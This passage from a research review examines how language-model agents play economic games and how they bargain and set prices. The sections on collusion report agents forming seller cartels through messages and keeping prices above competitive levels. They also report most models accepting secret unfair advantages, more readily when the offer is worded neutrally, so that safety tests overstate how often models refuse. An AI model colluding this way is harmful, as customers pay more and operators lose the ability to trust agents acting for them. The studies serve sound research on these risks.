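| Neutral labels | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

Only Llama 3 8B defected, as a model reciting the textbook solution would. It cooperated every time once the game's name was removed and each payoff x became 2x + 1, a change that left the incentives intact. The three larger models almost always cooperated until the actions were relabelled. Cooperation can make sense in a long game, but renaming an action "Circle" gives a player no strategic reason to stop cooperating.

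Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also measured which action word Llama 3 8B favoured after each layer. The model favoured "Defect" through the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95 percent before falling to 39 percent at the end. This late swing disappeared when the actions had neutral labels. The researchers could move the final probability of cooperation from 0 to 92.5 percent by fixing the model's activity along a single internal direction. They conclude that the models are capable of equilibrium play but the action words suppress it. Their results with 48 randomly generated games and neutral labels count against this. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, came close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of those games, and Llama 3 70B in none.

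Newer models do much better with unfamiliar games. In the newly generated betting games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve, 99.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were as good as any available against an equilibrium opponent. The models' ranking in the betting games also closely predicted their ranking in six other new games, including a market and a negotiation. Memorised solutions cannot explain these results, although general knowledge of strategy from training presumably helps. The models playing sellers in the hold-up game also based their decisions on the game's numbers when the usual lesson about options was wrong.

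Disguising a well-known game is a weaker test of whether models rely on retrieval than inventing a new one. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote tic-tac-toe in several ways, including one based on a magic square, and the models' play hardly changed. In their written reasoning, the models often identified the game from its rules, so their steady performance may only mean that they recognised it. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* proposes a stricter procedure, in which experimenters first check that a game's payoffs and names are absent from the major public training datasets. If models rely on retrieval, their departures from equilibrium in such a game should resemble play in the most similar games in their training data. If the departures resembled human ones instead, retrieval could not explain why models and people differ.

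### Human habits

To detect imitation, experimenters need cases where people predictably fail to maximise their earnings. In the dictator game, a player who wants only money gives nothing in any mood, but people give more when they are sad. Tak and colleagues induced sadness in models by two methods and asked them how much of a sum between $5 and $15 they would give away. Models that reasoned before answering gave more when sadness was induced than in the neutral condition, as people do. Models without reasoning were less consistent. Sadness did not change the payoffs, so the models must have picked up this pattern from human text, and reasoning did not remove it.

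The hold-up game results suggest that models do not simply copy human behaviour from their training data. Human sellers often adapted the product without a contract and the models never did, even though accounts of people trusting their trading partners must be common in that data. A model can also know about human habits without sharing them. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, used what it recalled about people refusing offers to look for the lowest offer that would be accepted.

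### Instructions and assigned roles

An obedient model should follow the goal or role in its prompt even when the payoffs favour something else. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four agents play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. Each agent chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. All four protecting the environment was an equilibrium in 41 scenarios, and all four doing the opposite was an equilibrium in the other 12. One of those 12 described an embargo on green components that made polluting seven times as profitable as usual.

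The researchers either described the motives of each role or told the agents only to act strategically, and either showed the full payoff table or left the agents to infer the payoffs from the story. They tested small open models (Qwen 7B and 32B, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B). With role descriptions, the models almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. Without the descriptions, only the Qwen models reached it regularly, in 65 to 90 percent of games, and only when they had the payoff table.

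Role descriptions mattered more than payoffs here, but the measure exaggerates how much each agent ignored its incentives. An outcome counts as an equilibrium only if all four agents make the matching choice, so a single activist that campaigns is enough to rule it out. An activist described as wanting to protect the environment is also pursuing its assigned goal when it campaigns.

Qwen also probably didn't follow the payoffs once the descriptions were gone. The same change cut Qwen 32B's success in the 41 green scenarios from 96.1 to 16.6 percent, although the payoff table now showed that protecting the environment was an equilibrium. An agent that read the table correctly should have done well in both kinds of scenario. The instruction to act strategically may have prompted selfish choices regardless of the payoffs.

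Assigned personalities had a similar effect in the three-player public goods games that Huynh and colleagues ran in 2025. With a selfish personality, GPT-4o never contributed and Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2 percent of the time. Among newer models, an explicit selfish goal strongly affected some players in the collective-risk games but not the sellers in the hold-up games.

### A fixed taste for fairness

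*Benevolent Dictators?* reports that models often show a strong preference for fairness, though instructions in the system prompt change it significantly. If that preference is fixed, it should not depend on how many rounds of a game are left. Affonso used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which can test this because the prompt states the number of rounds and nobody can retaliate after the last one. In round ten, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet people still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time.

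Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 percent of the time in the first round and more than 54 percent of the time through the ninth, but never in the tenth. A strategic player that cooperated only while the other player could still respond would behave this way. A fixed preference or a human habit would not produce such a sudden drop.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 percent of final rounds, and Affonso suggests that it treats cooperation as valuable in itself. But across all rounds, it cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and only 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. If about 59 percent of its opponents cooperated in round nine, those two rates alone would produce the 57 percent. Opus may simply have copied its opponent's previous move in the final round, as it usually did in earlier rounds.

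The models' response to the cost of giving is also evidence against a rule that ignores payoffs. In the public goods games of Huynh and colleagues, each player could contribute 10 units to a pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared among the three players. A contributor got back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 of its own 10 units, so contributing always lost money in that round, but much less at the highest multiplier. The models contributed more often as the multiplier rose. A player that weighed the cost of helping against the benefit to others would respond to the multiplier, but one that only wanted equal payoffs would have no reason to.

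GPT-6 Astra's even splits depended on the history it saw. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing 10 points between one member of each group. Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. The experimenter then replaced the real history with a script in which each group favoured itself, and Astra gave its own group 5.6 points more than the other. When the script showed its own group favouring the other group, Astra favoured the other group by 6.7 points. The even splits had lasted in the original games because every copy opened with one and then saw only even splits.

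The agents were not acting strategically here either, since these were one-off decisions and they could have kept the points. The study attributes the behaviour to conformity, meaning that agents do what they have watched their group do. Experiments on bargaining rarely test this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 conformed less readily. It favoured its own group by only 0.8 points when that was the custom, but favoured the other group by 3.2 points when its own group had done so.

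### Features linked to giving

In their April 2026 study of altruism, Zhang and colleagues looked inside a model for the source of its giving. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to divide $100 in the dictator game without writing out any reasoning.

The researchers began with the "generous" and "selfish" prompts, which differ in only one word. For each layer of the network, they recorded the model's activity at the end of the prompt, which is a long list of numbers h, and took the difference:

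δ = h(generous) − h(selfish).

This difference combines many signals. To separate them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ, and the dot product δ · dᵢ measures how much of the difference lies along it. They kept features that scored highly, and with the same sign, for the original pair of prompts and for eight reworded pairs. The top 2,048 of these made up 0.024 percent of all features.

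The researchers then tested whether these features affect the model's choices. While the model processed the generous prompt, they replaced selected features with their values from the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that were relatively more active on multi-step reasoning problems lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a 27-point gap between the two prompts. Replacing a similar number that were more active on quick judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random selection of the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6.

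Finally, the researchers combined the differences in both groups of features into a single vector f and added it to the model's activity under a neutral prompt:

h′ = h + αf.

A positive α moved gifts toward half of the money, and a negative α moved them toward zero. The same vector raised and lowered offers in the ultimatum game. It also changed investments in a trust game, in which a partner receives triple the amount an investor sends and may return some of it. The average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent with α = 1 and fell to 2.8 percent with α = −1. The model's answers to three short arithmetic riddles hardly changed.

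These interventions show that the features can control how much the model gives, but they do not explain why it gives. The researchers found the features by contrasting "generous" with "selfish", so the features may represent an instruction to play a part more than concern for the recipient. The interventions also do not prove that these features produce the model's gifts when nobody intervenes.

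The model's behaviour as responder in the ultimatum game is hard to explain as altruism. When the vector pushed toward generosity, the model set a higher minimum offer. An altruistic responder would accept less, because refusing costs the other player money. A preference for equal splits fits the result better, as does a general pull toward the middle of the range. Riddles with one correct answer cannot rule out such a pull. The results also do not show whether the vector changed the model's response to the threat of rejection, which would require comparing its effect on offers with its effect on gifts.

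### What explicit reasoning changes

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, asked whether models become more selfish when they think longer. The question comes from a much-debated finding that people who decide quickly in a public goods game tend to contribute more. In a single-round game with four players, where the pooled contributions were doubled, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered at once, but in 33 percent of trials when it used a 15-step chain of reasoning.

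The steps themselves may explain part of the fall. GPT-4o generated them from the original prompt, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". This gave the model a selfish goal that was not in the original prompt.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, running each game 100 times per model. In each cell, the first figure is for the model without explicit reasoning and the second is for its reasoning counterpart.

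| Models | Share given as dictator (%) | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma (%) | Contributed to the public good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50, 42 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47, 30 | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49, 28 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41, 32 | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

The reasoning models gave less in every game, but the size of the difference varied greatly, and the models in the first three pairs also differed in training. The Claude pair is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same model with and without extended thinking, and cooperation fell by only 4 to 6 points with thinking on. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without explicit reasoning. Training evidently matters at least as much as the time a model spends thinking.

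The effect of reasoning on punishment, however, varied by model family. When models could pay to penalise a player who had mistreated another, o1 did so in 59 percent of trials, compared with 98 percent for GPT-4o. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less often, but the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished more. In a single round, punishing costs money and earns nothing, so reasoning cannot simply have turned these models into payoff maximisers.

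When reasoning lowers a model's giving in a dictator game, the model is responding to its own payoff, which is weak evidence of how it responds to social incentives. The ten-round games in mixed groups are more relevant. In these, o1 contributed more when it played alongside GPT-4o. It still earned more than GPT-4o within those groups by free-riding, but all-o1 groups averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. These models are from 2024 and early 2025. The recent models in *CoopEval* cooperated when games were repeated, so newer reasoning models can take the future into account.

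### Differences between providers and generations

The 25 models Affonso tested differed little in how well they coordinated with others, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The trend over time depended on the company. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. A business that replaced its negotiating agent with a newer version from the same company could get one that cooperates much more or much less often.

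The highest and lowest scores are not quite comparable because the models faced different opponents. The 16 mostly smaller models played one another as well as scripted opponents, while the nine leading ones, including Opus 4.6, played only scripted opponents, and played each combination once. A model that repays cooperation will score higher against friendlier opponents, which may explain some of the gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models, at about 40 percent, and its larger ones, at about 70 percent. The contrast between GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash is more reliable because both were in the group of 16.

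Affonso attributes the differences to how companies train their models, probably in the later stages, since all models are initially trained on much the same material. This is plausible, but the study compares finished models, so it cannot isolate the effect of any stage. Some of the tilt toward cooperation may come earlier. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the late swing toward "Cooperate" already existed before instruction tuning, which then altered it.

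Recording errors can also look like differences in character between models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked their earlier study and found that a cap on answer length had cut off some models before they chose. The software replaced the empty answers with fixed moves, so the strategic profile they had published for Kimi K2 was invalid.

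### Pattern or purpose

Huynh and colleagues attribute models' play to statistical patterns from training, combined with the incentives and context in the prompt. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the models are "strategic actors", based on tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It argues that memorised moves could not have succeeded without reasoning, because the opponents were too unpredictable and the end of each game too uncertain. It also notes that models from different companies played very differently, although they had presumably learned from the same literature.

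Neither point is decisive. A stored rule such as repaying each move in kind works in many situations without any forecast, and later training could favour different rules in different models. The results in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) fit this account. Models matched or outperformed the best of 240 classical strategies, but they adapted less well than people when conditions changed.

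Part of the dispute is about words. A model can learn a method for finding the best reply as a pattern in its data, and a person who learned to bargain from books still has a goal. Pechon-Elkins and Chun avoid the question by asking only whether behaviour is consistent with keeping, updating and using a picture of what others know and want. Huynh and colleagues similarly define a "behavioural intention" as a rule that turns past moves into the next one. A model could follow such a rule without intending anything in the ordinary sense.

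The two sides make different predictions about how models respond to changed circumstances. If play rests on shallow patterns, a new label or story should alter it, while a change in payoffs often should not. If play is goal-directed, a model should play the same way when only the wording changes and find another way to its goal when the usual one stops working. Neither prediction depends on where the goal came from.

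Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study of a bluffing game supports the first view for some models. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other's claim. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate from 8 percent to about two-thirds but left Claude Haiku's near 59 percent. Each model's typical bluffing rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any equilibrium did. A bluffing rate that stays the same when the prompt is reworded therefore isn't enough to show that a model has a goal, because a fixed tendency to bluff would produce the same result.

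Sellers without a contract in the hold-up game also pass the harder half of the test, because they made the same choices when the wording changed but different ones when they could name the price.

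## What this means for systems of many agents

Businesses already use AI agents to bargain for them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that an agent on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu haggles on behalf of individual sellers. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports that the clothing retailer ASOS has a bot that haggles with customers. These examples don't show how the agents behave when a supplier threatens to leave or a rival can shut them out.

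In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models traded employees' real belongings and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* describes four versions of the market, and employees exchanged goods based on the results of only one. In two of the versions, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus got better outcomes, probably because of the model, since the assignment was random. But the participants all worked for one company, the sums were small, and the versions differed in their models rather than their bargaining rules, so the results reveal little about social incentives.

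Evidence on how language models set prices or negotiate supply contracts comes almost entirely from simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies began using language models to set prices too recently to produce public data at scale. The closest field evidence concerns older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted the software but not when only one did.

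### Deals at an outsider's expense

A seller that keeps its price high because a rival would retaliate against a cut is responding to a social incentive, much like a player who contributes to a common pool to avoid exclusion. When sellers cooperate in this way, customers pay the higher price without having any say in the arrangement.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a 2025 online study of 13 models, put three buyers and three sellers in a simulated auction for eight rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its cumulative profit. Agents could send messages, but their instructions didn't require it or suggest a purpose. All 13 models used messages to form cartels in some games. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns making the most profitable sales.

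The model o3, one of the 13 under test, read the records and scored each agent's conduct for illegality on a scale up to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4, with Claude Opus 4 at 36 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 39 percent and o3 at 51 percent. These percentages are weak evidence of how often the models colluded, because they depend on one model's reading of competition law, and that model also judged its own games.

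The scoring also treated some agreements between a buyer and a seller as misconduct. In games where sellers could not message each other, Claude Opus 4 arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52, and scored 9 for it. Such an agreement undermines a sealed-bid auction but would be an ordinary deal in most markets. The prompt may also have encouraged this behaviour by telling agents that a separate system handled risk checks. Comparing prices with and without the messaging channel would measure the harm better.

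Sellers can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the term "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for prices above the competitive level that algorithms reach without anyone designing them to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), language-model agents quickly reached such prices, partly to avoid price wars, and seemingly harmless changes to the prompt greatly affected how high the prices went.

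In October 2026, Lee extended this work to markets with four sellers, using four companies' cheapest models, run with little or no reasoning. Each unit costs 1 to make. If all four sellers compete, they charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per period. If they act as a joint monopoly, they charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that period. If the others then return to competitive prices for good, the seller gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later period, so the cut is profitable only if the chance of another period is below 0.14/(0.14 + 0.12), or about 54 percent.

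The models were told to maximise long-run profit in a game of unknown length, so they could have kept prices high as a strategy. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 earned 79 percent of the extra profit available from acting as a monopoly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 percent and a DeepSeek model 24 percent. GPT-5 nano earned none of it, but customers did not benefit because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

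Results from markets with a mix of models give reason to doubt that a threat of retaliation kept prices up. Gemini opened with the highest prices and settled at the highest level, but once a market had settled, it responded to a new undercut by cutting its own price only about one time in five. Its rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. A seller that tends to choose high prices can therefore raise the price for customers without threatening retaliation, and it may earn less than the sellers that follow it.

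Keppo and colleagues came closer to isolating the incentive. They prompted agents based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to maximise profit over either a long or a short horizon.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level (%) |
|---|---|
| Two with short horizons | about 0 |
| One long, one short | 10 |
| Two with long horizons | 22 |
| Two long, only one with full data on past prices | 7 |
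| Three with long horizons | 36 |
| Four with long horizons | 11 |
| Five with long horizons | 3 |

The first three rows fit a strategic response, since a seller that values future profit has more to lose from a price war. However, the experimenters changed the goal in the prompt, not the chance that the sellers would meet again. Limited data also weakens retaliation, because a seller cannot punish a price cut it does not notice.

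The software that runs the agents can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied markets for identical products, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set one price per period after seeing the full history of their rivals' prices could keep prices high. Prices moved toward the competitive level when agents saw only a summary of past results and periodically chose probabilities for a range of prices. A regulator who inspected only the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

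Sellers can collude even when they use different models. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) examines in theory how sharing a model can make collusion easier, but in Lee's experiments, markets with a mix of models were not, as a group, significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Collusion can also take forms other than high prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier simulations in which firms run by language models divided up a market by specialising in different goods, without communicating directly.

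Telling models not to collude doesn't reliably stop them. Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which banning collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but enforcement from outside the models did. Keppo and colleagues, however, found that GPT-5 mini did respond to a prompt about avoiding collusion.

Whether a model refuses an unfair advantage can also depend on whether the offer calls it unfair. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered 12 models a secret advantage over other players in competitive games and told them it was unfair. Ten accepted at least 98 percent of the time. The two that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted when the description was neutral, and newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern. A safety test that calls the advantage unfair may therefore overestimate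 how often a model will refuse in practice.

### What an owner decides by delegating

An owner who delegates bargaining to a model chooses the model, its role and its prompt. Liang and Xu measured how much these choices matter in 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.2. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Each unit cost 30 to produce and sold for 60 in shops, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

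The prompt also gave each side a discount factor, δ, which multiplied its payoff for every round of delay. A high δ makes a bargainer patient, and patience is a source of power. To see why, suppose both sides know the demand. Let x be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes, and y the seller's share when the seller proposes. Each proposer has to offer the other side what it could get by waiting, so

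1 − x = δ(seller) × y and 1 − y = δ(buyer) × x.

Solving these gives x = (1 − δ(seller)) / (1 − δ(buyer) × δ(seller)). A buyer with a factor of 0.9 facing a seller with 0.4 gets 94 percent. If the factors are reversed, the buyer gets 16 percent.

| The owner's choice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Patience set in the prompt | Buyers got 71% of the gains when they were the patient side and 40% when sellers were |
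| Company that made the model, with the same model on both sides | Buyers got 40% with OpenAI, 50% with Google and 70% with Alibaba |
| Which of two companies' top models sells and which buys | Swapping them changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points |
| Capability of the model | Weakest, middle and strongest models achieved 91%, 96% and 99% of the possible joint gain |
| Written messages allowed | Agreement was 98.9% with messages and 96.4% without; effects on the split varied by model |

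Patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the design could explain. That figure depends on how widely Liang and Xu varied each factor, and a narrower range of patience would have lowered it. The agents responded to patience in the right direction, but less than the calculated equilibrium predicts. Buyers got 71 percent in one case and 40 percent in another, while the equilibrium, which allows for the buyer's private information, gave them about 91 and 13 percent. Both sides' patience is reversed between the two cases, so comparing them does not isolate how agents respond to the other side's patience.

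Stronger models usually gain more than weaker ones, and this held among OpenAI's models. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent of the gains and a GPT-5 mini buyer got 35.2 percent. But capability was a poor guide to how models from different companies would fare against each other. Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest models in the study, kept only 27 percent of the gains on average when it sold to the top models from OpenAI and Google. An owner who chose a supplier's agent by its general reputation for intelligence could lose most of the gains.

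Some concessions were mistakes. The prompts told agents to reject any contract that would lose money, yet the weakest models from each company agreed to contracts that lost one side money in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle group and none for the strongest. A simple program can catch many of these errors before anyone signs. For the seller, it would only have to check that the payment exceeds 30 times the quantity. This check would not have stopped Qwen3-Max from selling to Gemini 3 Pro for 21 percent of the gains, because those deals were usually profitable. To prevent such concessions, an owner has to state an acceptable minimum or review the deals.

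Stating the owner's true preferences in the prompt did not always produce the best result either. Sellers earned the most on average when the prompt stated the owner's real patience, whichever of the nine models was used, but this was true of buyers with only four models. With the other five, buyers earned more when the prompt made them less patient than their owner. In standard bargaining theory, a more patient buyer gets a larger share, so these agents apparently used their patience badly. Both sides received zero if they failed to agree, so the study does not show how the agents would respond to a partner who had an alternative to the deal.

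### People across the table

When an agent negotiates with a person, the outcome also depends on how the person behaves. In March 2026, Fu, Hanaki and Wang had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4. The players alternated offers for up to three stages. Each stage of delay reduced the first player's points to 60 percent of their value and the second player's to 40 percent.

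If both players cared only about points, the first would offer 16. The first player could demand all 100 in the third stage, so it would accept 60 in the second, leaving 40 for the other player. Because of the delay, 40 in the second stage is worth only 16 to the other player in the first. People offered far more, averaging 38.2 points to the AI and 41.7 to other people. GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of 260 games.

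People accepted opening offers below 50 about equally often from a person (85.3 percent) and from the AI (86.0 percent). Acceptance rose to 97.6 percent in a third version, where the AI's earnings could go to another participant. Fu and colleagues attribute the rise to concern for that participant. But the instructions told people only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, so some may have accepted because they thought the AI's points could become theirs. This ambiguity is unfortunate because the third version is the most relevant to real markets, where bargaining agents nearly always represent somebody.

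Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to judge decisions in the dictator and ultimatum games. People rated an equal split the most appropriate gift, whether it came from a person or from a language model acting for a person. For eight of the 11 possible splits, however, they judged the model's gift less appropriate than the same gift from a person. They also considered it more acceptable to refuse a model's offer than a person's, though the difference was clear only for offers of more than half. They did not object more when a model refused an offer than when a person did.

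The participants were judging what is appropriate and were not turning down their own money. Even so, an owner cannot assume that others will blame only the software for a selfish offer.

### Making cooperation pay

Owners can also change the rules under which their agents interact. In an April 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of supporting cooperation. They tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which took part with and without reasoning, and prompted each model to maximise its own points.

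The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price receives that amount plus $2, and the other receives that amount minus $2, so each has a reason to name a slightly lower price than the other. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the returns.

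Mediation and contracts can work in a single round, unlike repetition and reputation, which rely on future rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, betraying a cooperator raises a player's payoff from 2 to 3 and leaves the victim with 0. If both players sign a contract requiring the betrayer to pay the victim 2, betrayal earns 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating is also better against a defector, since it earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of the 1 from mutual defection.

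A mediator can achieve the same result by choosing moves for players who delegate to it. If both delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects on that player's behalf. A player who refuses to delegate can then get at most 1 against a partner who delegates, while two players who delegate get 2 each.

The table gives average payoffs across all four games, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column is from a simulation in which successful models gradually replaced the others.

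| Rule | All six models | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation: a partner's own past | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation: also the past of earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an added rule, only the older GPT-4o cooperated much, about half the time outside the public goods game. Results also differed between games, and the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma. When reputation was added to the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most models were quick to free-ride or undercut in the first round, before anyone had a record. Contracts suited the public goods game, where 94 percent of the models' proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the trust game, every model except Claude struggled to write such a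 contract.

Contracts produced the largest joint gain, but the agents did not share it evenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Side payments let one agent profit from another's poor bargaining, so a rule that gets agents to cooperate can still leave the owners of weaker agents with a smaller share.

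Tewolde and colleagues also tested the prisoner's dilemma with a 70, 80 and 90 percent chance of another round. In repeated games with the same partner, this made no difference to cooperation. That is consistent with strategic play, because cooperation in this game is worth sustaining at any chance above 50 percent. With reputation, though, the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though the incentive to cooperate was weaker.

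Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same rules could help competing sellers collude. In the pricing experiments, repeated dealings already help keep prices high, and a contract that punishes undercutting would help further. Marketplace operators therefore have to decide which agents may make binding agreements and whose consent they need.

### What a veto protects and what it blocks

The most direct way to protect an outsider is to give it a veto. In Ali's conflict games with GPT-4.1, a unanimity rule stopped every deal that would have harmed a party, but 22 of the 24 votes ended without agreement.

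Those failures came largely from poor proposals, but a veto can also block agreement among agents that calculate perfectly. *Does the grand coalition form?* (Heitzig, 2026) analyses negotiations in which parties sign and cancel agreements over time, and each new agreement needs the consent of everyone it covers. One example is countries linking their carbon markets. Together they gain most from a single global market, but a country that sells many permits may do better in a smaller market without competing sellers. It can veto the global agreement in the hope of signing later on better terms.

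In Heitzig's model, a complete agreement, meaning one that covers everyone, lasts once the parties reach it, and three parties always reach one eventually. Four or more parties are certain to reach one only under further conditions, such as everyone preferring any complete agreement to any partial one. Heitzig found a four-party example in which two pairs form and dissolve forever, but it relies on an earlier, weaker definition of a worthwhile move. It is not known whether endless cycling can happen under the current definition.

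When negotiation is fast, parties can lose little by holding out. Suppose a complete agreement is worth 100 per period to the whole group, and the present arrangement is worth 80. In the model, the group loses (1 − δ) × 20 from one period's delay, where δ is the weight the parties give to the next period compared with the current one. This loss is 2 when δ is 0.9 and 0.02 when δ is 0.999. For agents that can answer an offer within seconds, δ is close to 1, so they lose almost nothing by refusing. A deadline or a fee for each failed proposal would increase the loss, but it would also put pressure on parties with a good reason to refuse.

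A marketplace could instead decide by majority but cancel any deal that leaves a party below its fallback payoff. In Ali's four-plan game, this rule would have blocked the offer of 77/33/71 without requiring the requester to vote. It would also stop a party from holding out for more than its fallback. But somebody has to verify the fallbacks, since each party gains by exaggerating its own.

### Testing a three-agent purchasing system

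Suppose three clinics, A, B and C, use purchasing agents from different companies to place a joint order that saves $100,000. A's agent proposes how to divide the savings in whole thousands of dollars, and all three agents vote once. If the proposal fails, the clinics buy separately and save only their fallback payoffs, which are $10,000 for A, $10,000 for B and $20,000 for C. If it passes, the contract binds all three, so a clinic without a share saves nothing.

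If each voter accepts any share above its fallback, A can win a majority by giving B 11, the smallest share that secures the one other vote A needs. Under unanimity, A must also give C 21. An experimenter can change one fact at a time and compare the proposals with these predictions.

| Change | Best division before (A/B/C) | Best division after (A/B/C) | What counts as a response |
|---|---|---|---|
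| Majority rule becomes unanimity | 89/11/0 | 68/11/21 | C's share rises |
| B's fallback rises from 10 to 30, majority rule | 89/11/0 | 79/0/21 | A replaces B with C as its partner |
| B's fallback rises from 10 to 30, unanimity | 68/11/21 | 48/31/21 | B's share rises |

The change in B's fallback is the hardest test to pass with a fixed strategy. B's share should fall to zero under majority rule but nearly triple under unanimity. An agent that always rewards the party with the better alternative will get the majority-rule case wrong, and one that always splits equally will not change its proposal in either case. The direction of the change matters more than the exact amounts, because a cautious agent may offer more than the table predicts when it is unsure how the others will vote.

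Testing the effect of possible future dealings requires a decision after the vote. Suppose the division is fixed at 68/11/21, and A's agent collects the full 100 before paying the other two clinics their 32. The prompt gives the chance of another identical order and says that the other clinics will buy separately from then on if A keeps the money. Keeping it gains A 32 now but reduces its share from 68 to 10 on every later order, a loss of 58 each time. Paying is worthwhile only if the chance of another order is above 32/(32 + 58), or about 36 percent.

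The experimenter should compare chances on either side of that threshold, such as 20 and 80 percent. Paying more often at 80 percent would count as a response to the incentive. An agent that pays in both cases has not responded, but its partners have good reason to prefer it.

The two prompts in each comparison should differ only in the sentence stating the fact, and the experimenter should repeat the comparison with, say, 20 differently worded pairs. If the change had no effect and C's share was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2 percent of the time. The experimenter should also rename the clinics and reorder them on the page, neither of which should affect the proposals. If these edits change the shares as much as the voting rule does, the result is not good evidence of a strategic response.

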